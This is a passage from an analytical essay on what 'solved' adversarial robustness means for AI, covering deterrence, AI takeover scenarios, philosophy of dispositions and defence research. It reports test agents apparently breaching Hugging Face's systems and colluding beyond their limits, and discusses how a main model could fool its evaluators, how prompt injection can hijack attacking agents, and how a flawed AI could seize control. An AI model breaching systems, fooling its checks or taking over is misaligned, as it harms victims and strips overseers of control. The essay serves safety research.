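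The usual comparison of an attacker's gain with its cost wouldn't have worked for these agents. Knowing how a scorer works has no market price, so there was no monetary gain to compare. OpenAI paid for the computing, and the agents had no opportunity cost in the ordinary sense, because OpenAI had set them to work on the test and they had nothing else to earn. The security hole at Hugging Face only had to be useful to an attacker with plenty of time, which the agents had. Florêncio and Herley's model leaves out such attackers because it covers only people who want money.

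Two other ways of forecasting would have done better. Researchers have warned for years that AI systems will attack whatever scores them, and Gleave built much of his 2023 agenda on this warning. Someone who took it seriously might have listed an AI under test as a possible attacker, although they would probably have expected it to attack its own scorer, not other companies. The other way is to ask who makes an attractive target. Hugging Face is close to the third group that Raff and colleagues single out, since other companies build its models into their products. Raff and colleagues were roughly right about the victim, but they wrongly expected the attacker to be a hacker who wanted to reach those customers.

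The Hugging Face breach shows that a list of known attackers can't be assumed to be complete. A defence that attackers were unable to get through would have worked as well against these agents as against equally skilled thieves, but one that relied on nobody having a reason to try would have failed, and nobody at Hugging Face could have foreseen that by studying thieves. The breach is little evidence about whether companies should pay for robust models, because the agents broke into computers and a more robust model at Hugging Face wouldn't have stopped them. It is also a single incident, so it can't be used to estimate how often such breaches will happen.

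### Fear of retaliation

An attack that would benefit the attacker may still not happen if the attacker expects to be punished for it. Gleave thinks this kind of deterrence could become the main protection for AI systems if nobody ever solves adversarial robustness. He imagines a highly capable AI that wants what is best for people, but that others can trick into acting against them. Hostile states, probably helped by their own AI systems, would have good reason to try, and so would any misaligned AI already at large.

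If all the important systems are exploitable, each side can badly hurt the others. Gleave compares this to mutually assured destruction, in which nuclear powers don't attack because the victim would strike back. A state that discovered who had attacked its AI could respond with a cyberattack, political pressure or military force. This threat would make large attacks rarer, and attackers would mostly limit themselves to spying, which is harder to notice, and to narrow operations such as Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges.

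Gleave himself calls this arrangement unstable, first because victims often can't tell who attacked them. A country can usually see where a missile came from, but it usually can't see who sent a message to its AI. In the earlier example, a 50% chance of a $1 million punishment was enough to deter an attack that cost $100,000. If the attacker can hide well enough to reduce that chance to 20%, the expected loss, including the cost of the attack, falls to $300,000. That is less than the expected gain of $500,000, so the attack becomes worthwhile.

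His other reason is that almost anyone can attack an AI, while only nine states have nuclear weapons. If each state had a 1% chance per year of attacking despite the threat, the chance of at least one attack in a year would be about 9%. If 1,000 groups could each exploit an AI, and each had the same 1% chance of doing so, at least one attack in a year would be practically certain.

The Hugging Face breach makes both problems look worse. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, but OpenAI didn't find out until July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out. noze also reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. If the victim had been a government's AI, that government might have spent those days deciding how to respond to an attack that no other government had ordered. It also isn't clear what a threat of retaliation would have meant to the agents,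 since as far as anyone knows, they had no country, money or freedom to lose.

Threats can still work on the company that runs the agents. OpenAI had a reputation to protect and regulators to worry about, and Fortune reports that it now monitors its agents' reasoning and tool use much more closely. Such threats give the company a reason to control its agents rather than deterring the attacker directly, so they work only as well as that control does.

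#### Agreements not to attack

Gleave mentions another fallback that would be friendlier, an agreement between AI systems. Most of these systems and their owners would lose from a conflict, so they have a reason to sign, as states do with arms control treaties. Unlike states, the systems might be able to alter themselves so that they provably couldn't attack other signatories.

It is hard to check that the others have really done it. A system that had changed itself in this way could no longer strike back at a partner that had only pretended to, so the agreement needs a very reliable test. Mutual threats allow for some distrust because each side keeps its weapons. The test might also have to withstand an AI trying to fool it, which brings back the problem of exploitable helper systems. The agreement also does not restrain outsiders. Its signatories would be as exploitable as before, and most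 of the 1,000 groups in the example above would not have signed.

If neither threats nor agreements hold, Gleave expects a bad outcome unless one AI gains enough of a lead to defend itself against everyone else. He allows that fighting between AI systems might mostly transfer wealth between owners, which would be less destructive than an ordinary war.

### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang apply deterrence earlier, before anyone has built the most powerful systems. They argue that a state which got far ahead in AI could dominate its rivals, or could lose control of its AI and endanger everyone. Its rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded, and since every state knows this, none can expect a bid for dominance to succeed. They call this situation mutual assured AI malfunction.

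The sabotage could start with spying and hidden interference in a training run. A state that needed to go further could launch a cyberattack on a data centre's power supply or cooling, and eventually bomb the building. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think states are already more or less in this situation, because large data centres are hard to hide and protect. They want governments to make it more stable by agreeing on which steps are more serious than others, building data centres away from cities, and letting rivals verify some of what they are doing.

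Critics doubt that a state would know when to act. Everybody can see a nuclear explosion, but the decisive step in AI might be a better algorithm known only to the few people who discovered it. A state that waits for clear evidence may act too late, and one that acts on a guess may attack a harmless project. Critics also object that a nuclear power threatens to hit back after an attack, whereas under this proposal a state has to strike first, perhaps at a country with nuclear weapons, because of something that hasn't happened yet. Its rivals may not believe that it would, and if it does, it may start the war it wanted to avoid.

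It's also uncertain how much sabotage would achieve. Developers can keep copies of a model in many places and spread training over several sites, so an attack might delay them by a few months. As with Gleave's version, the threat is aimed at governments. It gives them a reason to restrain their own companies, but it can't deter an AI that acts without anyone's permission, as the agents in July did.

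A supporter could answer that nuclear deterrence was full of uncertainty too, and that a state unsure how its rivals will react may be more careful. That's a fair reply to the worry about exact thresholds, but it doesn't help much if the rivals can't see what is going on at all.

Under this proposal, peace depends on each side being able to break the other's project, so better defences could provoke an attack. If a state made its training runs and data centres very hard to attack, the threat against it would become less believable, and its rivals might strike before the work was finished. Making the model itself more robust wouldn't prevent much of the sabotage, which would hit buildings and power lines. In Gleave's account, by contrast, retaliation is a poor substitute for systems that nobody can exploit, and people would be glad to do without it.

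## An exploitable AI that takes over the world

In VojtaKovarik's example of an exploitable AI that takes over the world, the would-be attackers have lost the means to attack, so what they want or fear no longer matters. By contrast, a state that leaves a rival's AI alone for fear of retaliation can still attack it if the fear passes.

Suppose an AI has a flaw that makes it hand over everything it controls when it receives a certain kind of message. Finding such a message costs $1 million in computing, and 1,000 groups have the money and a way to reach the AI. Before any of them succeeds, the AI gains control of the world's armies and data centres. It then denies everyone else the computing needed for the search and closes the channels through which outsiders could send it messages. The flaw is still there, but nobody can find or deliver a message that exploits it.

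### The four meanings before and after

| Claim | Before the takeover | After the takeover |
|---|---|---|
| No attack exists | False | False, if any message counts as a permitted attack |
| No attack is affordable | False | True of everyone alive, but false of an attacker with $1 million and access |
| No attack is worthwhile | False for anyone who wants what the AI controls | True, but only because nobody can attack at any price |
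| No attack happens | True so far, by luck | True |

Whether an affordable attack could exploit the AI depends on whether the attacker must be a real person or can be a hypothetical one with specified resources. After the takeover, no one alive can get the computing or the access. But an attacker with $1 million and a way to send the AI messages would still succeed, whether or not such an attacker exists. The cryptographers' definition also concerns a hypothetical attacker, because it doesn't require anyone to own a machine that could perform the stated number of steps.

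None of the four claims is about the AI's aims, so the answers are the same for a misaligned AI and a benevolent one, but the consequences are very different. If the AI is misaligned, the catastrophe has already happened, and an attack can hardly make things worse. A tester who counted only the *extra* harm from an attack would find even the strongest claim true, since no message could add a catastrophe to the existing one. Some attacks would reduce the harm. People who used the flaw to regain control would be exploiting the AI, so if nobody can exploit it, they have lost what may have been their last chance to stop it.

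A successful attack on a benevolent AI is much worse after the AI takes over the world, because so much more depends on the AI. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, writes of a similar situation that "all the eggs are in one basket." Suppose that before the takeover, attackers exploit the AI about once a year, each time costing the world 0.01% of its wealth. After the takeover, an attack succeeds only once in a thousand years on average, but the attacker gets all of the world's wealth. The expected loss still rises tenfold, from 0.01% to 0.1% of the world's wealth a year.

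Bostrom's "singleton" is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. It can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and it controls major matters such as taxes and territory. It could be an AI, a dictatorship or a democratic world republic, and it could be good or bad. An AI that somebody could still overthrow through a flaw would not be a singleton by this definition, so people would need to know whether a particular AI that looks dominant has really become one.

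Gleave's scenario of a single AI with a decisive lead requires less, because the AI only has to be able to defend itself against weaker attackers. It might leave them to run their own affairs. Gleave thinks such concentrated power would bring its own risks but might still be better than constant conflict between AI systems. He also suggests that rivals who foresaw this conflict might agree to build one AI together that would try to balance their wishes. He compares this to the Baruch Plan, an American proposal after the Second World War to give the United Nations a permanent monopoly on nuclear technology. An AI that gained its lead by agreement could have the same flaw as one that seized power, and its lead would hide the flaw just as well.

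### Can vulnerability change when the AI doesn't?

The question of whether the AI in this example is still exploitable after the takeover resembles an older one about dispositions. A disposition is a property, such as fragility, that concerns what a thing would do in certain conditions. A glass is fragile because it would break if someone struck it, even if nobody ever does. Philosophers disagree about whether all dispositions are intrinsic (dependent only on the thing itself) or some are extrinsic (dependent on its surroundings too).

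Jennifer McKitrick argued in *A Case for Extrinsic Dispositions* (2003) that some dispositions are extrinsic, and vulnerability is one of her examples. She imagines a city that bombers could destroy. Its people then build a defence system outside the city that shoots down every hostile aircraft. The city is no longer vulnerable to an air strike, although the city itself has not changed. An identical city without the defences would be vulnerable, so vulnerability must depend partly on what is outside the city. She makes the same point about a key, which can no longer open a certain door once somebody changes the lock.

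On this view, VojtaKovarik's example is literally correct. The AI's control of the world works like the city's defence system, and the AI stops being vulnerable without any change to its neural network. Philosophers usually have to imagine perfect duplicates, but anyone with an AI's files can make one. A copy of the ruling AI, running in a world with well-equipped attackers, would be vulnerable even though the original was not.

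Park (2017), in *Against Extrinsic Dispositions*, replies that the city was vulnerable all along. A thing can have a disposition it never shows, and if somebody destroyed the defence system, the city would be vulnerable. Park also traces the vulnerability to the city's atomic structure, as one might trace a glass's fragility to its structure. The defences don't affect that structure, so they can't remove the vulnerability.

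The first two points don't settle much. McKitrick agrees that a disposition may never show itself. She would also say, "If somebody destroyed the defences, the city would be vulnerable," since she thinks the city would *become* vulnerable again.

A more serious problem is that Park's definition allows too much. He says an object has a disposition if there is any condition at all under which it would interact with another object in a certain way. According to Park, the key can still open the door after the lock has changed, because it would do so if somebody put the old lock back. By that reasoning, an ordinary house key can open any bank vault, since somebody could fit a matching lock to the vault. Every cipher with a short key would also be breakable, because an attacker with enough time and computing power could try every possible key. Park's kind of vulnerability is therefore useful for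 asking whether any attack exists, but it doesn't account for limits on the attacker's resources.

Park makes a better argument by imagining a universe that contains only a piece of glass. There is no hammer to strike it, but the glass still seems fragile because it is just like fragile glass in our world. An AI that has removed all its rivals is in much the same position. It seems odd to say the AI fixed its flaws by removing everyone who could exploit them.

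McKitrick could accept this about glass, though, because she claims only that *some* dispositions are extrinsic. "Fragile" may describe the material, while "vulnerable" describes the danger a thing is in. For example, putting a vase in a strong case makes it less vulnerable, but people wouldn't say it makes the vase less fragile.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes an approach, defended by the philosophers Choi and Gundersen, that makes the choice of word less important. They say that a glass surrounded by packing material isn't disposed to break when struck, but is disposed to break when struck without the packing. Similarly, the ruling AI isn't exploitable as things stand, but is exploitable by an attacker whom its power doesn't hold back. McKitrick and Park could both accept these two statements and still disagree about which one "vulnerable" should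 refer to. Someone who defines solved robustness doesn't have to settle that disagreement, but does have to specify which statement the definition is about.

### The effect on a forecast

Gleave forecasts a 20% chance that adversarial robustness is solved before transformative AI, a 45% chance that it is solved after, and a 35% chance that it never is. Some of that 35% may be worlds in which an exploitable AI takes over and nobody can use its flaws any more. Neither Gleave nor VojtaKovarik gives a figure for these worlds, but if they made up 10 of the 35 points, for example, counting them as solved would change the forecast to 20% before, 55% after and 25% never.

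| | Before | After | Never | Solved at some point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gleave's forecast | 20% | 45% | 35% | 65% |
| Takeover worlds counted as solved | 20% | 55% | 25% | 75% |

The chance that somebody eventually solves the problem seems to have risen by 10 points, even though no system has become harder to attack. Someone who expects the first transformative systems to be exploitable would also become more optimistic, because the chance of a later solution in those worlds would rise from 56% (45 out of 80) to 69% (55 out of 80).

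The forecast can also improve when takeover by a flawed AI becomes more likely. If new evidence of such a takeover moved another 10 points out of "never", the result would be 20%, 65% and 15%. A reader who saw only the headline number would think that researchers had made progress. People betting on whether the problem gets solved would have a reason to bet on "solved" when they heard that a takeover was approaching.

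Some of the 10 points might not belong in "after transformative AI" either, since an AI might take over before then. If 2 of the 10 points represented worlds where that happened, the literal reading would give 22%, 53% and 25%, and some of the worst outcomes would appear in the most encouraging category.

### Three ways to repair the definition

A better definition should sensibly classify an AI ruler with exploitable flaws, whether it is misaligned or benevolent. It should also classify a takeover by an AI with bad aims but no exploitable flaws as a terrible failure of alignment, not of robustness. The table shows how three repairs to the definition would classify these cases.

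| Definition | Flawed, misaligned ruler | Flawed, benevolent ruler | Flawless, misaligned ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gleave's wording, read literally | Solved | Solved | Solved |
| Fix the attackers in advance | Not solved | Not solved | Solved |
| Ask what would happen if a capable attacker tried | Not solved, unless the AI would repair itself in time | Not solved, unless the AI would repair itself in time | Solved |
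| Exclude catastrophic takeovers | Not solved | Solved | Not solved |

#### Fix the attackers in advance

A definition could require systems to withstand any attacker with, for instance, $10 million, a year to prepare, and the ability to send messages. The AI in the example would still fail after taking over the world, because the takeover doesn't change the kind of attacker it has to withstand.

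The definition has to describe attackers' abilities rather than name people or organisations. If it covered "the states and criminal groups that exist in 2026", the AI could pass by destroying them. A named list would also leave out unexpected attackers, as any list drawn up at Hugging Face before July 2026 would have.

Even a good description goes out of date, because a system that withstands $10 million of effort today may not withstand the same amount in ten years, when that money buys far more computing and better tools. The definition can also be too strict. If a benevolent ruler had made sure that nobody could ever spend $10 million on an attack, robustness would still count as unsolved under the definition because of an attacker who will never exist.

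The hardest choice is what access to give the attacker. Gleave suggests that developers could protect an early, vulnerable AI by training it on a computer with no outside connection, which most people would consider a legitimate defence. If the definition gives every attacker a way to send messages, disconnecting the computer doesn't count as a defence, but if blocking messages does count, so does the AI's takeover, because it also cut the AI off from attackers. One difference is that the developers can disconnect their own computer without taking anything from anyone else, but that is a judgement about what the defender may do, which the description of the attacker doesn't include.

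#### Ask what would happen if a capable attacker tried

A definition could also ignore who exists and ask whether a capable attacker *would* succeed. Philosophers have tried the same approach to dispositions in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it the simple conditional analysis:

an object is disposed to respond in a certain way to a stimulus if and only if it would respond in that way if the stimulus occurred.

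For an AI, the stimulus is a capable attacker's attempt to exploit it, and the response is a catastrophic failure. The analysis has well-known counterexamples, each with a close equivalent for AI.

One counterexample to the analysis is a live wire attached to a device that makes it dead whenever something is about to touch it. The wire wouldn't conduct electricity if someone touched it, so the analysis wrongly classifies it as dead. Philosophers call such a device a fink. An AI might similarly have a serious flaw that it would repair as soon as it noticed a strong rival. A capable attacker would then fail, so the AI would count as robust under the definition despite its current flaw. Perhaps that is the right verdict if the repair would come in time. But nobody would know whether it would until a strong rival appeared, and a repair finished even a day after the attack would be useless.

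Conversely, an AI without a flaw might respond to a new rival by rushing out an untested version of itself, with a flaw that the rival could exploit. The original AI would count as exploitable under the definition even before it had any flaw.

Packing material causes a different problem, because it keeps a fragile glass from breaking without making the glass stronger. Similarly, the ruler's control of computing and communications blocks attacks without making the ruler less exploitable. If "capable" means only clever, a capable attacker still can't get a message through, so the definition counts the ruler as robust. If "capable" also includes having computing power and access, the definition again has to describe the attacker in advance, with the difficulties that involves.

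An AI may also be harmed after an attack that didn't exploit it. In an example from the philosopher David Lewis, a foam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck, and a man who hates foam hears it and tears the dish apart. The dish isn't fragile, even though striking it led to its destruction. Similarly, an attacker's message might have no effect on the AI but frighten a neighbouring state into bombing the AI's data centres. A definition based only on what happens after an attack would wrongly count this as a failure of robustness.

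In Lewis's more careful version of the analysis, an object has a disposition if it has some intrinsic property that, together with the stimulus, would cause the response, provided the object kept the property for long enough. This handles the case of the AI that repairs itself, because the tester has to ask what would happen if the flaw stayed. Researchers do something similar when they attack a frozen copy of a system, as they did with KataGo. But Lewis's version doesn't handle the packed glass, which keeps its structure and still doesn't break when struck.

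*Unfinkable dispositions* deals with both by considering what the object would do in "ideal conditions", where nothing outside it would change the disposition or block its effect. This correctly counts the ruler as exploitable, because the attack would succeed if the ruler didn't control everyone else.

For ordinary AI agents, however, ideal conditions remove too much. The best protections against prompt injection are outside the model, such as CaMeL's rules or a $50 limit on refunds. If these count as outside interference, the test removes them and the agent is classed as exploitable, even if the company has made a serious loss impossible. If they count as part of the system, someone could argue that the ruler's armies are part of its system too. So this definition also depends on deciding which protections count as part of the system.

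Any conditional about a capable rival raises a further difficulty. The AI has no capable rivals *because* it took over, so a world with one may be a world in which the takeover failed or was later reversed. In that world, the AI might have fewer computers, different defences or a newer version of its software. People who agree about the actual AI could therefore still disagree about what a rival would have been able to do to it.

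#### Exclude catastrophic takeovers

The simplest fix is to add a condition, so that robustness counts as solved only if nobody can exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe and no AI has caused one by taking over. This rules out VojtaKovarik's example as most readers probably imagine it, with a misaligned AI in charge.

But the definition then mixes robustness with alignment. If a misaligned AI with no exploitable flaws took over, robustness would count as unsolved under the definition, even though the failure was in the AI's aims. The forecast would be partly about alignment, and nobody could tell from the final number how much of it concerned robustness.

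The added condition also doesn't rule out takeovers by a benevolent AI. In the illustrative forecast, suppose 6 of the 10 takeover points have a misaligned AI in charge and 4 have a benevolent one. Excluding catastrophic takeovers moves only the 6 back to "never", which gives 20%, 49% and 31%. The other 4 still count as solved, even though everyone in those worlds depends on an AI with a serious flaw.

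Takeover is only one way the attackers could disappear. A war might destroy the laboratories that could have found the flaw, or all capable governments might ban the research. The definition would need another exception for each new example. A definition that holds the attacker's abilities fixed avoids this problem and also keeps misaligned aims separate from exploitable flaws. It seems the best of the three for a forecast, provided that somebody also specifies which protections count and updates the budget.

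### Who could still exploit the ruler?

VojtaKovarik's example assumes that a takeover leaves no attackers. That may be true of some takeovers, but a ruler has more potential attackers than the example suggests.

The most obvious potential attackers are the people who survive. Bostrom says that an agency with a decisive technological lead could prevent others from catching up, especially in areas essential to its security. An AI could therefore ban research that would uncover its flaws. Bostrom also thinks a singleton might stay stable forever if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it prevent internal challenges. A misaligned AI might have no reason to listen to anyone, which would make it particularly hard to attack with words.

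A benevolent ruler would probably be easier to reach. To do what people want, it has to find out what that is, so it can't close every channel of communication. Suppose one person in a million, out of eight billion, tries to trick it each year, and each attempt has a 1 in 100,000 chance of working. That is 8,000 attempts a year and about one success every 12 years. To reduce the risk, the ruler could watch people more closely or listen to them less, but either would make it less like the ruler they had hoped for.

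Bostrom makes a related point about how bad governments end. If one state ruins its economy, other states can overtake or invade it, its people can leave, and better ideas can arrive from abroad. None of this can happen in a bad singleton, so he suggests that a good one might keep a variety of societies within it as insurance. But if the singleton is an exploitable AI, independent societies that could correct its mistakes would also have the freedom and some of the resources to look for its flaws.

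Another AI could be more dangerous to an AI ruler than any person. A ruler that stops all other AI development avoids this danger, but may give up a lot of useful technology. A ruler that builds a more capable successor faces the same problem its makers did. It would have to train the successor, presumably with helper systems to score and check it, and the successor could learn to fool them. A ruler that was careless about helpers would be poorly suited to this. There may also be rivals beyond its reach. Bostrom points out that a world government wouldn't count as a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilisations were close enough to matter.

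The ruler also has to trust itself, which is difficult if it runs as millions of copies. The copies share any flaw, and they may be well placed to find it, as Gleave notes about systems that consult copies of themselves. Copies with the same aims would normally have no reason to attack each other, but they would have different experiences, and one that received misleading information might pass it on to the rest. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart worked together, which suggests that separating copies isn't always easy. If ten million copies each had a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong in a year, about ten would go wrong every year, and the ruler would need some way to stop them from misleading the others.

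Finally, the search for better scores continues after a takeover. If the ruler keeps training itself on a flawed reward model, training will keep finding that model's errors, as it did before. The ruler's planning could also lead it towards plans that its values wrongly favour, as in the earlier discussion of Turner's argument. It would have more computing power for this than any earlier planner, and no outsider could object to the result.

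VojtaKovarik's claim that such an AI "is no longer exploitable" is therefore true only if the AI ignores all or nearly all input from its subjects, has no powerful rivals, has copies that agree with each other, and no longer trains itself on anything it could fool. A misaligned AI could perhaps meet these conditions more easily than a benevolent one. But even a small remaining risk adds up if the AI stays in power for a long time. If the risk is 0.1% a year, the chance that someone or something exploits it passes 50% after about 700 years.

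### Flaws before the takeover

Whether exploitable AI makes a takeover more or less likely depends on which AI has the flaws. Flaws in the systems around a misaligned AI make a takeover easier, as VojtaKovarik warned.

Small weaknesses can add up to a large one. Suppose an AI needs to gain control of ten important systems, each of which depends on a different kind of software. If it has a 50% chance of breaking into each one, its chance of getting all ten is about 0.1%. If worse security raises the chance for each system to 90%, its chance of getting all ten rises to about 35%. And if all ten systems run on the same AI model, a single flaw may open them all, so a 50% chance of finding that flaw gives it a 50% chance of getting all ten.

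Flaws in the misaligned AI itself can help people defend against it. One commenter on Gleave's post calls adversarial examples a weapon people could use against AI, and argues that solving robustness would let AI systems protect themselves. An AI that has to talk to people may find it hard to keep secrets from them. For example, testers might jailbreak it and get it to admit that it has already broken into one of the company's servers. A jailbroken AI may also make things up, so the secret should be one that testers can verify, as they could here by inspecting the server.

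The comment also mentions the much less likely idea of fighting robot armies with adversarial examples, but treats one version of it fairly seriously. Armies already use image recognition to choose targets, so they should probably think about camouflage that fools computers as well as people.

Some experimental evidence suggests that defenders can exploit an attacking AI's flaws. In *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) used prompt injection against AI agents carrying out cyberattacks. Their defence could disrupt the attack or take over the attacker's machine, and was over 95% effective in their experiments.

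That experiment tested 2024 models in isolation. Leading models have since become much better at resisting injected instructions, largely because developers want to protect their users. An agent that ignores a criminal's hidden instructions will probably ignore a defender's too, so progress against one of the main dangers of AI agents also removes a way of stopping them. The experiment is also weak evidence about takeover, because an AI capable of takeover would probably expect people to try such tricks.

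The comment suggests that developers could try to keep the benefit without the danger by making AI systems robust in most ways but leaving a few weaknesses that only the developers know about. Gleave adds that they might be able to hide such a weakness so well that finding it would be as hard as breaking a code. He also thinks a main system with flaws could be acceptable in some settings, for instance if it has no outside connection and people use it only to help build a safer successor. Flaws in helper systems have no similar advantage, because a misaligned main system could exploit those flaws to get through training.

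But secret weaknesses have problems. Whoever steals the secret gains power over every AI that has the weakness, and a large company would have trouble keeping the secret for years. An AI that suspected it had a hidden weakness could also train a replacement from scratch without finding the weakness, though it would have to make sure that the replacement shared its aims. The comment concedes that people would most need these weaknesses after AI systems had started retraining themselves without permission, which is also when the weaknesses would be most likely to disappear. Its author thinks that solving robustness is better on balance.

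Gleave agrees that flaws in a main system can be useful, but doubts that people would have long to use them. If a practical solution to adversarial robustness exists, he expects transformative AI systems to improve themselves until they find it. Testing an AI in this way would then be worthwhile only after it became dangerous and deceptive and before it repaired itself, a period that could be quite short. He still thinks such tests could give an early warning.

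His argument depends on a practical solution existing. If nobody ever finds one, a misaligned AI would keep its flaws and people could go on looking for them, but outsiders could also go on exploiting the AI systems meant to protect everyone. People could also lose their chance to use the flaws before the AI repairs them, because a misaligned AI that took over would leave people without the computing power or access they needed. Suppose an AI becomes dangerous in January, would take over in June and would not repair itself until December. If people needed four months to notice the danger, they would have about one month left to act before the takeover.

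## What each definition says to work on

Funders and researchers will count different work as progress depending on which of the four meanings of "cannot be exploited" they use. For example, a proof that rules out certain attacks is progress towards "no attack exists", while a police unit that catches attackers is progress only towards "no attack is worthwhile" and "no attack happens".

### Research that each meaning favours

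To show that no attack exists, researchers need to know the worst that any permitted attack could do. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, point out that calculating this exactly is too hard for most practical systems. Researchers can only put limits on it:

harm from the best attack found ≤ worst possible harm ≤ most harm that a proof allows

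Better attacks raise the lower limit on how often a system can be made to fail, and better proofs reduce the upper limit. The gap between these limits is large for language models, because most proof methods can't handle models that large or the variety of possible texts. The definition "no attack exists" therefore favours work on proofs and on training methods that produce systems people can prove things about.

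Guarantees also reduce accuracy. DensePure, the leading method of 2022 for image classifiers, labelled 84% of unaltered pictures correctly, an accuracy that models without guarantees had reached four years earlier. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, Gleave calls this loss a "robustness tax".

Under the definition "No attack is affordable", the work is to make attacks take more resources and to measure how much they take. The UK AI Security Institute does this by testing how much effort an attacker needs. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, count the attacker's computing instead. Two models that both break within ten attempts get the same score on the usual success rate, even if one breaks on the first attempt and the other on the tenth. Ehghaghi and colleagues think defenders should aim for a minimum computing requirement high enough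 to deter realistic attackers, not for perfect robustness. They also found that the computing needed to break a single model varied up to fivefold between kinds of harm, so an average can make the model's weakest area look better protected than it is.

If the aim is only to ensure that no attack is worthwhile, money can go toward changing attackers' incentives. Investigators could get better at tracing attacks, courts could impose heavier penalties, and companies could store less that is worth stealing. Research on cooperation between AI systems might also help them reach agreements not to attack each other, though Gleave suspects that sufficiently capable systems could do this research themselves.

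Defining robustness as "no attack happens" favours keeping attackers away. Gleave suggests training an AI on a computer with no outside connection or, less extremely, using a closed environment with a short list of permitted users. Neither protects a helper system from the main system it is checking, because the two have to interact. Developers could still limit what the main system knows about its helpers.

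### Why FAR AI put fault tolerance first

Gleave proposes three research directions: understanding the problem better, finding better defences, and fault tolerance, which means limiting the damage an exploited component can do. He is most excited about fault tolerance. Many people already work on defences and have made only modest progress, whereas he considers fault tolerance for AI alignment highly neglected and plausibly tractable. He still thinks some approaches to defence are underexplored, such as training that aims only to prevent catastrophic mistakes.

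He compares better defences to fixing the bugs in a program, and fault tolerance to limiting what the program may do if someone exploits a bug. A few core components still have to be trustworthy, but securing those is easier than securing a large, complicated system. In the expected-harm formula, fault tolerance reduces the harm from each successful attempt, but not the number of attempts or their chance of success. That suits Gleave's definition, which rules out only catastrophic outcomes. CaMeL applies the same idea by restricting what a fooled agent can do.

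#### Isolation and independent checks

Gleave first proposes keeping the main system and its helpers as separate as possible. Some helpers only inspect the main system, for example by testing it or examining its internals. The main system should have no way to query these helpers, and developers shouldn't use their results to train it.

That last rule is hard to keep because a company that has spent heavily on a model is unlikely to throw it away over one failed check. The company will probably adjust the training and try again, and the model may then pass without being any safer.

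His second proposal is to use several helpers of different kinds, so that at least one might raise the alarm. Suppose a misaligned system has a 20% chance of fooling each of three checks. It fools all three 0.8% of the time if the checks fail independently, but 20% of the time if the same trick works on all of them. Gleave warns that tricks often carry over from one model to another, and that a system could combine several tricks, so a vote among similar models isn't enough. He would rather combine methods that have little in common. Even then, if a company retrained and retested a misaligned system 50 times, with an independent 0.8% chance of it fooling all the checks each time, the system would have about a 33% chance of passing at least once.

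#### Going back to a checkpoint

Isolation is limited when the helper supplies the scores that the main system trains on. One option is to optimize the main system less strongly against those scores. A system that learns by imitating people has little reason to exploit anything, but it gets only about as good as the people it imitates. Developers can start from such a system and choose how much further to train it.

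Another option is to correct the evaluator and retrain the main system from an earlier saved copy (a checkpoint), as in the exchange about human feedback. With regular resets, the evaluator doesn't have to handle each new trick correctly the first time, as it does in ordinary training, but only has to avoid falling for the same trick repeatedly. Developers can also compare the systems trained with the old and corrected evaluators. If the two behave very differently, the main system may have been exploiting the old evaluator.

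The method depends on somebody correcting the evaluator, and developers have to pay to run the same stretch of training more than once. It would also work badly if a new trick followed every correction, as happened with KataGo.

When Gleave made this ranking in 2023, he said fault tolerance needed more work before anyone could be confident in it. His view that progress on defences would be slow has held up reasonably well, since Rando and colleagues still considered even the simplest version of the problem largely unsolved in 2025. Fault tolerance is probably less neglected than it was, at least for AI agents, because OpenAI and Google now work on limiting what a fooled agent can do. Neither company's work shows that isolation or checkpoints would stop a main system from exploiting the helpers that train it.

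### How attack and defence change with scale

Gleave also wanted to know how robustness changes as models grow. If capability improves faster than robustness, people come to rely more and more on systems that remain easy to exploit. If both improve at the same rate, the balance between attackers and defenders may stay about the same. If robustness improves faster, the problem might more or less solve itself. In 2023 he knew of no quantitative measurements that could settle this.

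*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024), a study FAR AI helped produce, tested two families of language models: Pythia, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5, with 0.5 billion to 14 billion. Most of the tasks were classification, such as deciding whether an email is spam, so that everyone could agree on what counted as a mistake.

Size alone wasn't a reliable defence. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million.

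Howe and colleagues then used adversarial training, with 200 new attacked examples in each round. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack's success rate from over 90% to under 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation in total.

#### Which side gains more

To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues measured how much computing an attacker needs for a 2% success rate after the defender has spent a given amount on adversarial training. The relation is roughly

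attack computing needed ∝ (defence computing)^s

and s was below 1 at every model size they studied. If s were 0.5, for example, a defender who spent four times as much would force the attacker to spend only twice as much. Attackers therefore gain more each time both sides double their spending.

But the defence needed surprisingly little computing to begin with. On spam, an attack that used about a millionth of the computing needed to train the original model succeeded half the time. After adversarial training that used a hundred-thousandth of that computing, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. Ten attacks therefore used about as much computing as the whole defence, and each attack was on a single message, while the training protects every message. An attacker who found one trick that worked on many messages would need much less computing per message.

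For a given amount of defence, larger models needed more computing to attack. Howe and colleagues conclude that if this trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large model could eventually take more computing than defending it.

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed part of the same data to estimate how much computing a defence needs to reduce an attack's success rate on spam to 10%. The amount grew as N^0.60 for a model with N parameters, with a 95% interval for the exponent of 0.42 to 0.78. A model ten times larger therefore needs about four times as much computing to defend, but ten times as much to train. The computing used for defence fell from about 0.3% of that used for the original training in the smallest model to 0.03% in the largest, which had 2.6 billion parameters.

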